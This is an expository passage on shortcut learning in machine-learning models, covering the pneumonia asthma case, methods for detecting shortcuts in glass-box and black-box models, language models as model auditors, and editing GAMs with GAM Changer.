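For sound, we know which shortcuts the training data contained. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on clips in which one sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five classifiers learned the shortcut. For example, recall for liquid sounds dropped from 0.847 to 0.579 on clips without the accompanying female speech.

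The researchers masked short pieces of each clip to find those that affected the prediction most. Six audio-language models described these pieces, and another language model listed the sounds that kept coming up. A sound stayed on the list if at least three of the six models agreed on it. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. The lists included laughter for applause, male speech for cars and speaking for liquids. For birds, where the shortcut was wind, the list gave only a vague clue. It included "bird chirping" and "continuous sound" but didn't mention wind.

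Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their scoring was lenient. A classifier without a planted shortcut passed if its list contained the right sound, whatever else was on it. The list for the clean applause classifier also included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". Someone who didn't know the answer might well have investigated all three. Crowd noise could be a real shortcut, since 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related labels.

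### How much each method needs to know

These methods ask for quite different kinds of help, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Readable by design? | What people must supply about the shortcut or task | What someone must judge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | Last step only | Nothing beyond the usual labels | Whether each stored patch is a valid clue |
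| Concept bottleneck model | Last step only | A list of concepts, usually with labels | Whether the scores mean what their names suggest |
| TCAV | No | Examples of the suspected shortcut | Whether the model should use it |
| SpRAy | No | Nothing in principle, but strong hints in practice | What the images in each group share |
| CFKD | No | An expert who can classify altered images | Nothing further, if the expert is right |
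| UNMASK | No | A description of the task | Little, since language models do most of the judging |
| Audio method | No | Nothing about the shortcut | Which sounds on a short list don't belong |

Prototype networks and the audio method are the fairest to compare, because both give a person a list to check and neither requires a suspected shortcut in advance. The prototype network has the advantage that its patches are used in the calculation. The audio method's descriptions are only guesses about a black box, and language models can mistake applause for an explosion. But its lists had at most four entries for each sound, while ProtoPNet has ten patches for each species and doesn't explain in words what the network matched.

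Concept bottleneck models need more information than UNMASK and may reveal less. A bottleneck shows only the concepts that someone has listed. If the network uses the background and the background isn't listed, it can affect the prediction only through the scores for other concepts, where a reader is unlikely to notice it. UNMASK and the audio method can identify patterns that nobody listed.

None of these studies gave reviewers a prototype network and a black box with the same hidden shortcut, so we can't say which would have exposed it more often. The newer black-box methods also had an easy test in one respect, since every training clip for the affected sound in the audio study contained the shortcut. A pattern present in one clip out of twenty might never have appeared on the list.

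## Where does the knowledge that identifies a shortcut come from?

To call a pattern a shortcut is to judge that the model uses it and that it will fail or do harm in the model's intended use. Usually, people investigate the pattern because they have also judged it odd. In Pittsburgh, these three judgments drew on different knowledge. Reading the asthma rule showed what the model used, and medical knowledge made the rule look odd. To see that it was dangerous, the doctors also had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics and that the model would help decide whom to admit.

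How odd a term looks is a useful but unreliable clue to whether it is harmful. The breakfast term in the diabetes model looks odd but is harmless. In the invented example where 20% of asthmatics die in intensive care, the asthma term looks normal but badly understates the danger.

A glass-box model shows which features it uses, but Haufe and colleagues question whether it always makes sense to say that a model "uses" a feature. In their example where $x_1 = y - x_2$, the model gives $x_2$ a weight of 1, even though its predictions are statistically independent of $x_2$.

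Judging whether a pattern is odd or harmful takes information from outside the model, and training rarely supplies it. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that people build machine-learning models mostly without regard to the theories of the field they are used in. For instance, the EBM algorithm works the same way on data on pneumonia deaths as on data on bicycle hire.

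### Searching the curves for odd shapes

Doctors often act on round numbers. *Death by Round Numbers* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) uses this habit to search for odd patterns automatically. Creatinine, for example, is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Without treatment, the risk of death should rise smoothly as creatinine rises. If every doctor starts treatment at the same creatinine level, the observed risk will drop suddenly at that level, but if doctors follow the threshold loosely, the risk will rise to a peak and then fall.

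In a later version of the work, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues produced both shapes in simulations. They then fitted EBMs to the Pittsburgh pneumonia records and to three successive releases of MIMIC, a database from a Boston hospital. The releases supplied 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays that included intensive care.

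To test for a jump, the method takes an EBM's curve $f$ and makes a copy $\tilde f$ in which a straight line replaces the step at one threshold. It then calculates

$$T = \log P(Y \mid X, f) - \log P(Y \mid X, \tilde f),$$

which is positive if the patients' outcomes $Y$ fit the step better than the line. Suppose 20% of the 400 patients just below a threshold die, and 10% of the 400 just above it. Compared with a line that falls evenly from 20% to 10%, a sudden step gives a $T$ of about 2.7, so these deaths are about 15 times as likely under the step.

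The method tests for a hump by looking for the point where a curve stops rising and starts to fall. The researchers refitted the curves on 100 random resamples of the patients to see how much each curve varied by chance. The table shows four of the patterns they describe in the Boston data.

| Measurement | Pattern in the risk curve | Change across the three releases |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat | Much weaker |
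| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Smoother, except at 80 |
| Sodium | Risk falls above 150 mEq/L | Present in all three |
| Creatinine | Risk peaks at 3–5 mg/dL, then falls | Stronger in the latest |

The latest release also records treatments. Doctors' use of continuous dialysis rose sharply when creatinine reached 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL, and they gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the asthma explanation because the researchers could see the treatment change where the risk changed.

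The creatinine pattern still doesn't prove that treatment caused the fall in risk. Some patients with very high creatinine may already be on long-term dialysis and in intensive care for something less serious. The 2022 paper linked the pattern to 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States, but a risk curve can't establish that link. The main text of the 2025 article leaves that figure out and says firm causal conclusions will need prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time.

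Much of the knowledge in these automatic tests comes from people. The designers assumed that untreated risk changes smoothly. They also set the method to ignore dips, because a dip usually marks a healthy range, such as 135–145 mEq/L for sodium. Otherwise, it would have flagged many medically normal curves.

Some harmful patterns don't produce an oddly shaped curve. Asthma is a yes/no feature, so its curve is just two points and neither test applies. The 2025 article reports that asthma lowers the odds of death by about 20% in the pneumonia records, but it calls this paradoxical on medical grounds. A smooth curve that rises too gently would pass both tests.

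The tests can also produce false alarms. Chang and colleagues found that tree-based GAMs sometimes show jumps where the true curve is smooth. Resampling the patients helps remove jumps that arise by chance, but not those that the fitting method tends to create.

### Comparing hospitals and periods

A pattern that comes from the way one hospital works should change at a hospital that works differently. In the invented example, 6% of asthmatics die in intensive care and 30% would die in ordinary care. If hospital $h$ gives intensive care to a share $\pi_h$ of its asthmatics, and chooses them without regard to how ill they are, their death rate is

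$$P_h(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.06\,\pi_h + 0.30\,(1-\pi_h).$$

In the other imagined world, where asthma itself protects people and intensive care adds nothing, the rate is 6% everywhere.

| Share of asthmatics in intensive care | Deaths per 1,000 if intensive care saves them | Deaths per 1,000 if asthma protects them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 108 | 60 |
| 0% | 300 | 60 |

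Records from the first hospital alone can't distinguish the two worlds, but records from both hospitals can. Someone who knew both hospitals' shares could also extrapolate from 60 and 108 deaths to predict 300 with no intensive care. This works only if the asthmatics at the two hospitals are equally ill to begin with.

A pattern that holds across hospitals or data releases can still be a shortcut. If every hospital gives all its asthmatics intensive care, comparing hospitals won't expose the shortcut. The real pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and asthma still looked protective. The published models pooled these hospitals, so they don't show how much the effect varied, but we would expect it to persist if most hospitals treated asthmatics promptly. The sodium pattern also appeared in all three releases of the Boston data, and Lengerich and colleagues attribute it to treatment.

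Some methods search for stable patterns automatically. *Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) describes invariant causal prediction, which looks for features that predict the outcome with the same distribution of errors in every environment, such as every hospital. Asthma could also pass that check if all the hospitals treated it the same way.

Measuring equipment is a more promising case, because it often does differ between hospitals. Vlontzos and colleagues studied it with TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. In their simulation, some columns carry a patient's true health and others carry an artefact of the hospital's equipment. The artefact has no effect on recovery, but an unmeasured factor, such as patients' social background, influences both. For a simpler linear model, they prove that the weight on the artefact is

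$$w_S = \frac{\alpha \rho_S}{\alpha^2 + \lambda},$$

where $\rho_S$ is the artefact's covariance with the outcome, $\alpha$ is how strongly it appears in the data, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. As long as the artefact is correlated with the outcome, no penalty can bring its weight to zero.

More data did not help either. The researchers measured reliance on the artefact as the ratio of how far predictions moved when its values were swapped to how far they moved when the health values were swapped. Where the artefact was a strong clue, this ratio rose in the linear model from 2.0 with 16 examples to 3.5 with 512.

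Their correction copies each labelled example and replaces the copy's artefact values with those of a patient from another hospital, so TabPFN has examples in which the artefact changes but the outcome doesn't. This cut TabPFN's ratio from 5.78 to 0.07.

The correction required data from at least two environments and a way to tell which columns carried the artefact. In the simulation, the researchers knew which columns these were because they had created the data. For real data they suggest, among other options, picking out columns whose averages differ a lot between environments. That works in the simulation because the average patient is equally healthy at every hospital. Real hospitals also differ in how old and how ill their patients are, so someone would have to know which differences were artefacts.

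Removing the model's reliance on the artefact didn't improve its predictions either. In new environments, TabPFN's error was 3.49 before the correction and 3.54 after. Simply drawing the same number of examples from each training environment reduced it to 3.18. Vlontzos and colleagues also tried the correction on 16,382 pancreas cells measured with five technologies, after adding an artificial link between the artefact and the outcome. When they estimated the artefact from the data, the ratio fell from 3.4 to 0.4, but the error rose from 1.74 to 9.12. They explain that the swapped examples no longer resembled data from any real technology.

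### External validation and trials

External validation, which tests a finished model at another hospital, also works better at detecting shortcuts when that hospital's practice differs from the original's. The invented model with asthma as its only feature had an AUC of 0.524 on patients treated in the old way, and it would score the same at any hospital with the same practice. At a hospital where asthmatics get ordinary care, its AUC would be about 0.42, which is worse than guessing and would reveal the problem. Validation at one hospital with different practice can therefore be more informative than validation at 50 that treat patients as the original hospital did.

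A randomised trial doesn't need a hospital with different practice, but it can be slow to reveal harm. Suppose a trial assigns pneumonia patients at random to the old policy or the model's, and the only effect of following the model is that asthmatics lose intensive care. If a tenth of the patients have asthma, the overall death rate rises from 10.5% to 12.9%. The trial would need about 2,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

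By then, about 84 of the 280 asthmatics in the model's group would have died, instead of 17. A safety committee that looked at asthmatics separately could stop the trial much sooner, but it would need a reason to do so, which reading the model beforehand could provide.

### Language models as reviewers

Recognizing that a pattern is odd often requires knowledge of the subject, which large language models may have because they are trained on a great deal of medical text. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could review an EBM trained on the pneumonia records. The whole EBM was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so they supplied each curve separately as a list of numbers, then asked GPT-4 to combine its summaries of the curves. They released their software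 as TalkToEBM.

GPT-4's overall list of surprises covered heart rate, blood pressure, creatinine, sodium and two other blood tests. GPT-4 also flagged impossible negative values in the records for albumin, a blood protein. It suggested that risk might fall at very high creatinine because there were too few patients or because the sickest got more aggressive care. The human experts favoured the second explanation.

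GPT-4's list didn't include asthma, the best-known problem in these records. It also flagged as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, which looks like a false alarm because low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in seriously ill patients.

One answer that the researchers call correct is wrong. They asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient. The age curve has a value of 0.29 at that age, and GPT-4 converted this directly into a probability:

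$$\frac{e^{0.29}}{1+e^{0.29}} \approx 57\%.$$

This leaves out the model's baseline. About 11% of the patients died, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.09. Adding 0.29 gives −1.80, or a risk of about 14%. The same mistake made aging from 80 to 85 appear to add 3.4 percentage points to the risk, when the true figure is less than one. Lengerich and colleagues made this mistake even though they explain elsewhere in the paper that an EBM keeps its baseline in a separate term, so even people who know these models well can overlook it.

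The pneumonia case is also a poor test of whether a language model can recognise a new shortcut. The records have never been public, but many papers discuss them, so a language model could repeat the asthma explanation without working it out. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older model, for surprises without showing it any curves, it invented five, including that smokers die less often. GPT-4 replied that it had no model to look at.

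Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, turned curves upside down to test whether GPT-4 was reading them or recalling familiar patterns. In a model of *Titanic* survival, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 described the swapped curve correctly and called the result counterintuitive. It also read 64 of 75 values correctly from various curves and found the largest jump in 27 of 31. These results suggest that GPT-4 was usually reading the curves, but they don't show how well it could tell a harmful pattern from a useful one.

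Newer language models can do this kind of review without a GAM. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on models trained with data from a stroke trial of 19,435 patients in 36 countries. The eight original models were a logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees and a neural network for each of two outcomes. Another 24 models were copies of these with one planted flaw each. The flaw made the model underestimate the risk for a group of patients, reverse the effect of a known risk factor or add a sudden step to its predictions. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and see the predictions.

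In Liu and Yang's tests, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures involved the same reversed risk factor in a logistic regression, which is a readable model, so the black boxes were no harder to check than the readable models. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself to recognise the other seven reversals. A program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang had given it a list of established risk factors.

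The longer lists of problems were less useful. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed, mostly because the effect was real but small. In 15% of the 1,089, the researchers could not find what the report described in the model at all. Runs on the original models listed an average of 17 problems, compared with 10 for the flawed copies. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but when no flaw was planted, the first item was often not a serious problem.

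GPT-6 Astra also flagged 601 relationships in the original models as ones doctors wouldn't expect. Only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Every relationship that held up also kept its direction when the researchers left out one country at a time, but this is a weak check on confounding because it could catch only a pattern that depended on a single country. Holding up in later patients is evidence against chance, but a pattern produced by treatment could also hold up if those patients were treated the same way.

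The study is more informative about strange behaviour than about shortcuts. Liu and Yang added the flaws to the models' outputs, so the flaws did not come from the patients' care, and the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for. It also described the patients and the outcome, but not the decision that the model would inform. A term like the asthma one can be right for an insurer but dangerous for a hospital, so no reviewer could have judged it without knowing that decision.

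Language models can also suggest what might lie behind an association. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gave four of them summaries of medical studies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all proposed reasonable unmeasured confounders and correctly calculated E-values. An E-value is how strongly a confounder would have to be associated with both the exposure and the outcome to explain a result away. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

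$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}.$$

One of the summaries was about smoking, with effects between 1.259 and 2.132. If these are risk ratios, the E-values are about 1.8 and 3.7. ChatGPT judged that confounding might explain the smaller effect but was unlikely to explain the larger one. Smoking is another heavily studied subject, so recall may have helped here too.

A list of plausible confounders gives people something to check, but it can't show which ones affected a particular hospital's data. For example, a language model could have explained the blood-clotting shortcut at Münster only if someone had given it the hospital's records of changes to its tests.

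### Is transparency the missing ingredient?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when we can't understand the world through a model, the reason is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it describes, rather than the model being a black box.

One of her examples is a simple model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are the same kind. The board ends up segregated. Anyone can understand the rules, but they don't explain why real cities are segregated unless people choose homes this way. Evidence for that came only years later, and it was limited.

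Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs, and doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes unexpectedly badly, and Sullivan suspects that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating photographs. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although it relied partly on grooming and poses. We learn most from the melanoma network and least from the third, and Sullivan attributes the difference to the evidence outside the models.

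The asthma case partly supports her, since being able to read the rule wasn't enough to understand it. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) explains more precisely what was missing. Jensen points out that machine-learning models, unlike Schelling's, start from real data, so they are already connected to the world, but we don't know the causal mechanism behind the associations they find. The doctors in Pittsburgh supplied a likely mechanism for the asthma rule.

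Sullivan's comparison shows that outside evidence makes a difference when opacity stays the same. It can't show that transparency is unimportant, because all three networks are equally opaque. Her criticisms also depend on knowing something about what the models use, because someone has to identify a pattern before they can look for evidence about it. For example, we have to learn that the network responds to grooming before we can object that grooming has nothing to do with hormones.

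Sullivan accepts part of this. She says people need to know broadly what a model relies on, and she thinks tools such as heatmaps can show them enough. Adebayo and colleagues found heatmap failures that give reason to doubt that, and a glass-box model is more dependable for this purpose.

Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), gives transparency a larger role. It argues that when mistakes are more serious, people need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency. By that standard, a hospital that wants to use a pneumonia model for admissions should know which features lower the predicted risk and how the hospital treated patients with those features. An insurer that only wants to forecast deaths could manage with less of both.

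## Can a shortcut be repaired once it is found?

A GAM only adds up its curves, so someone can delete or redraw one without changing the others. Because each curve averages zero, deleting one barely changes the average prediction. In the invented pneumonia example, where one patient in ten has asthma, the model has a baseline of −2.16 and an asthma term of −0.59 for asthmatics and +0.07 for everyone else. Without that term, it predicts a 10.4% risk of death for every patient, close to the 10.5% death rate.

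Caruana and colleagues proposed repairing the real asthma term either by deleting it or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deletion is simpler because nobody has to choose a number, but it may not protect the patients.

### How far to move the asthma term

The logistic regression in the example has an asthma weight of −0.66 and a baseline that corresponds to an 11% risk. With a weight of zero, it predicts 11% for asthmatics, whose risk in ordinary care is 30%. A doctor who is sure only that the sign is wrong might reverse it, which gives 19%. The weight the hospital needs is +1.24, the difference in log-odds between a 30% and an 11% risk. (In the centred GAM, the asthmatics' value has to rise from −0.59 to +1.31, while the value for everyone else stays at +0.07.)

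Whether a rough correction is good enough depends on how scarce intensive care is. Suppose the hospital gives it only to patients whose predicted risk is above a cutoff. As before, 6% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 30% die without it.

| Asthma weight | Predicted risk for asthmatics | Deaths per 1,000 asthmatics, cutoff 8% | Cutoff 15% | Cutoff 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.66 (as trained) | 6% | 300 | 300 | 300 |
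| 0 (term deleted) | 11% | 60 | 300 | 300 |
| +0.66 (sign reversed) | 19% | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| +1.24 (correct) | 30% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Deleting the term saves no patients if the cutoff is 15%. It does save patients if the cutoff is 8%, but only because every patient then gets intensive care.

The figure of +1.24 can't come from the training table, so it has to come from other data, such as the records of a hospital that treats asthmatics on ordinary wards. If those records covered 50 asthmatics, 15 of whom died, the 95% confidence interval for the weight would run from about +0.6 to +1.8, which corresponds to risks of 19% to 44%. Even that range assumes that the 50 were as ill as the asthmatics in the original records.

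### Editing with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and other experts edit a GAM without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with a neighbouring value or set it to zero. The user can also make the selected part only rise or only fall. The program looks for the smallest change that achieves this, giving more weight to values that many patients have.

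The program also has safeguards. After each edit, one panel recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected range or for a group such as women. Another shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. A third keeps a dated history of edits, which users can explain or undo. Users have to confirm every edit before saving the model.

A physician and several researchers used GAM Changer to edit the pneumonia model. They deleted the asthma term, which they called a conservative step, and said further experiments should show whether the risk ought to be higher. They also changed the age curve, which dropped so steeply after age 100 that the oldest patients seemed no more at risk than people 30 years younger. The team set that part of the curve to the value for slightly younger patients. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two of the 5,000 patient records loaded into the program.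 Both patients had survived, but the edited model predicted that they would die. The program's panel of affected patients showed a disproportionate number of women. The case study describes no edits to the terms for chest pain and chronic lung disease, which Caruana and colleagues had also suspected.

Another physician edited a model that predicted which children received treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The predicted risk fell when blood pressure was very low, although low pressure is a warning sign. Only 19 of 5,000 children had readings more than 20 points below normal for their age, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the risk for them anyway, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. The predicted risk also jumped at high pressures. Those readings were probably errors too, but the physician left the jump in place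 for the same reason.

Seven data scientists then tried the program on a loan model and rated it, on average, 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 out of 7 for enjoyment. This shows that people can edit a GAM easily, but not that their edits improve it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is how an edited model performs in its intended use, and they planned to follow the sepsis model in a large hospital. Their study's closest evidence is one data scientist's remark that smoothing curves and making them monotonic had improved accuracy in deployment.

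### Shortcuts that survive the edit

Removing a feature before training can give a very different model from deleting its term afterwards. In the version of the invented example with an inhaler column, a well-fitted model trained on both the asthma and inhaler columns gives asthma a weight of −0.66 and inhalers a weight of about zero, so deleting the asthma term removes the shortcut. If the team instead drops the asthma column and retrains, the inhaler column gets a weight of about −0.58, which restores most of the shortcut.

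Caruana therefore advises developers to keep suspicious features during training, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and edit it once they have seen what it learned. *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a page of InterpretML's documentation for its EBM software, similarly recommends imposing monotonic constraints after training, because a model constrained during training may compensate through a correlated feature. The developers told Garve in *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion, that they had seen this happen.

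The advice works less well when the shortcut is already spread over several columns. In the example with six near-identical asthma columns, each has a term of −0.11, and deleting one term raises the predicted risk for asthmatics only from 6% to 6.7%, so the editor has to find all six.

Deleting a feature's curve can also leave part of a shortcut behind in the pairwise terms. In the earlier example, where asthma lowers the log-odds by 1 but only in patients over 65, the asthma curve contributes −0.67, and a heat map adds −0.33 for older asthmatics and +0.67 for younger ones. If someone deletes only the curve, a third of the shortcut remains for older asthmatics, and the model wrongly doubles the odds of death for younger ones. The EBM software has one command that removes a single term and another that removes a feature along with every term that uses it. Its tool for making a curve monotonic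 leaves the heat maps unchanged.

Sometimes it is better to repair the data than to edit the model. In the intensive-care records where someone had filled in missing lung measurements with 332, flattening the drop in predicted risk at that value would correct the prediction for sick patients who really had that reading. But it would also raise the predicted risk for the healthier patients whom nobody had measured. Giving missing values their own code, as Caruana recommends, lets the model treat the two groups differently.

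### Why accuracy can fall after a good repair

Replacing the dangerous asthma weight with the correct one lowers the invented model's AUC on patients treated the old way, so someone who watched only the accuracy panel would undo the repair. At a hospital where asthmatics get ordinary care, the same repair would raise the AUC from about 0.42 to 0.58.

But a fall in accuracy is not evidence that an edit was good. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) edited an EBM that predicted where the ground had slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. The model had learned that very shallow groundwater makes sliding less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had groundwater within 0.7 metres of the surface, and the ground had slid at just two of them.

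The team redrew the curves for groundwater, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest river, and changed parts of three heat maps. On the test sites, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. One of those 109 sites was 90 metres from a river and had shaken hard, but the ground did not slide. The original model got this right, mainly because it had learned that strong shaking near a river makes sliding less likely. The edited model wrongly predicted sliding, but Hsiao and colleagues trust that model more because its reasoning agrees with the physics.

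Hsiao and colleagues suspect that an unrecorded factor, such as soil type, explains the odd patterns. If so, the comparison with asthma is only partly valid. A hospital that follows the pneumonia model takes away the treatment that made asthmatics look safe, but firm soil will still be there in the next earthquake. The groundwater pattern might therefore be confounded but keep predicting well in Christchurch. The shaking pattern is more suspicious. In a single earthquake, each district shakes by a particular amount, so the model could be using strong shaking to recognise a district with firm soil, but another earthquake would shake the city differently. Testing both models on a second earthquake would help settle this, but Hsiao and colleagues compared them only on sites from the first.

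A rise in measured accuracy can be just as uninformative. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes an EBM for finding overshooting tops (domes of cloud that poke out above severe storms) in satellite images. The only labels available marked convection, which covers a much larger area. After the researchers edited two curves, the share of labelled pixels that the model found rose from 7.0% to 14.4%. They did not treat these scores as the best measure of the model, because even a perfect detector would leave out the labelled pixels that weren't overshooting tops. If only 30 of 100 labelled pixels were overshooting tops, it would find 30%.

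### Repairing a neural network

The Pittsburgh group could have repaired its neural networks too. Caruana and colleagues list three ways to do it, and the invented example with the inhaler column shows how they differ.

| Repair | Predicted risk for asthmatics (30% in ordinary care) |
|---|---|
| Retrain without any asthmatics | 11% |
| Retrain without the asthma column | 6.5% with an inhaler, 10.9% without |
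| Record every asthmatic as having died, then retrain | Nearly 100% |

Retraining without asthmatics has the same effect as setting the asthma weight to zero, and no proxy can bring the shortcut back, because the asthmatics' good results are no longer in the data. The group would also have had to remove the asthma input. If "no asthma" is coded as zero, training a network without asthmatics never adjusts the connections from that input, so they could keep their random starting values and change the predictions for future asthmatic patients.

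Recording every asthmatic as having died would get them all admitted. But it would also put a mildly ill asthmatic ahead of a critically ill patient without asthma and make the predictions useless as forecasts. Caruana and colleagues concede that this relabeling confuses care with death.

Someone who knows the correct weight can also repair the output directly. They run each patient through the network as if the patient didn't have asthma, then add 1.24 to the log-odds of those who do:

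$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x_{\text{no asthma}}) + 1.24 \cdot \text{asthma}.$$

Liu and Yang used a similar method to plant reversed risk factors in their stroke models. They calculated how much each patient's prediction changed when the factor was moved from a reference value to its actual value, then subtracted twice that change from the original prediction. This works on any model, so a known shortcut with a known correction is no harder to repair in a black box than in a GAM. Other features can still act as proxies for the shortcut in either kind of model, but the editor of a GAM can at least inspect the curve for a proxy such as inhaler use.

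The group rejected the networks because of other problems it might have missed, not because of asthma. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as an example of such a problem, but the main dataset's 46 features don't include pregnancy, so a glass-box model trained on those records couldn't have displayed a pregnancy term either.

The worry was reasonable in the 1990s but is less so now. In Liu and Yang's tests, GPT-6 Astra found every planted flaw that made a model underestimate the risk for a group of patients, the kind of danger in the pregnancy example. But each group made up at least 6% of the training patients, so a flaw affecting a smaller group might still go unnoticed in a black box.

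### Mistakes by the editor

An editor can remove a true effect as easily as a false one. The drop in risk after age 100 might have been real, and the physician and researchers who edited the curve had no data to determine whether it was. They reasoned that wrongly denying care to very old people would be worse than treating some who didn't need it. An editor may also delete a suppressor variable because it looks wrong, even though it improves the predictions.

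The same reasoning supports raising the asthma term when nobody knows which of the two imagined worlds is real. If asthma is dangerous, leaving the term alone leads to 240 more deaths per 1,000 asthmatics. If asthma protects people, a weight of +1.24 sends 1,000 low-risk patients to intensive care, which does them no harm in the example. But if beds are short, those patients may take beds that others need. Wang and colleagues note that whether it is safer to raise or lower predicted risks varies between diseases. In prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm than missed cases, they might prioritise lowering them.

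People sometimes edit a model to override patterns they believe. In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment was lower for applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven data scientists thought this made sense, since such people may have little borrowing experience. Two of those five raised the curve anyway. One said that other features would account for inexperience, and the other didn't want to penalize people for having no debt. A third left the curve's trend alone, and a fourth would have asked a finance expert first. Their choices may all be defensible, but they produce different models from the same data. Hegselmann and colleagues likewise expected reviewers to agree little about which curves to remove.

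One of the data scientists who raised the curve worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." An edited curve can also be harder to question than the original, because it looks sensible. A doctor who sees that asthma has no effect in the repaired pneumonia model gets no hint that asthma appeared protective in the records, or that the true risk may be much higher.

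GAM Changer addresses this with an edit history, which the same data scientist thought would help when documenting a model for auditors. Without such a tool, people often make similar changes less visibly. One participant trained several versions of a model and picked an accurate one whose trends looked right, and another dropped features whose curves seemed wrong. A dated edit with a stated reason is a clear improvement on these practices.

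The history doesn't show whether the reason for an edit is good, and Wang and colleagues say their safeguards don't guarantee protection against overfitting, bias or deliberate manipulation. Careful checking before the edit helps more. The satellite researchers first thought a strange spike in their brightness curve came from the shadows of storm clouds, which would have made it a useful clue. They went back to the images, found that it came from small low clouds and darker areas, and only then flattened it. They also found that too much fine-tuning made the model worse, so they advise against major changes based on a single example.

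A record is most useful when it gives the source of each number. If the entry for asthma is "+1.24, from 50 patients on ordinary wards at another hospital", a colleague can ask how ill those patients were and look for more like them, whereas if the entry is only "clinical judgement", the colleague can only agree or disagree.
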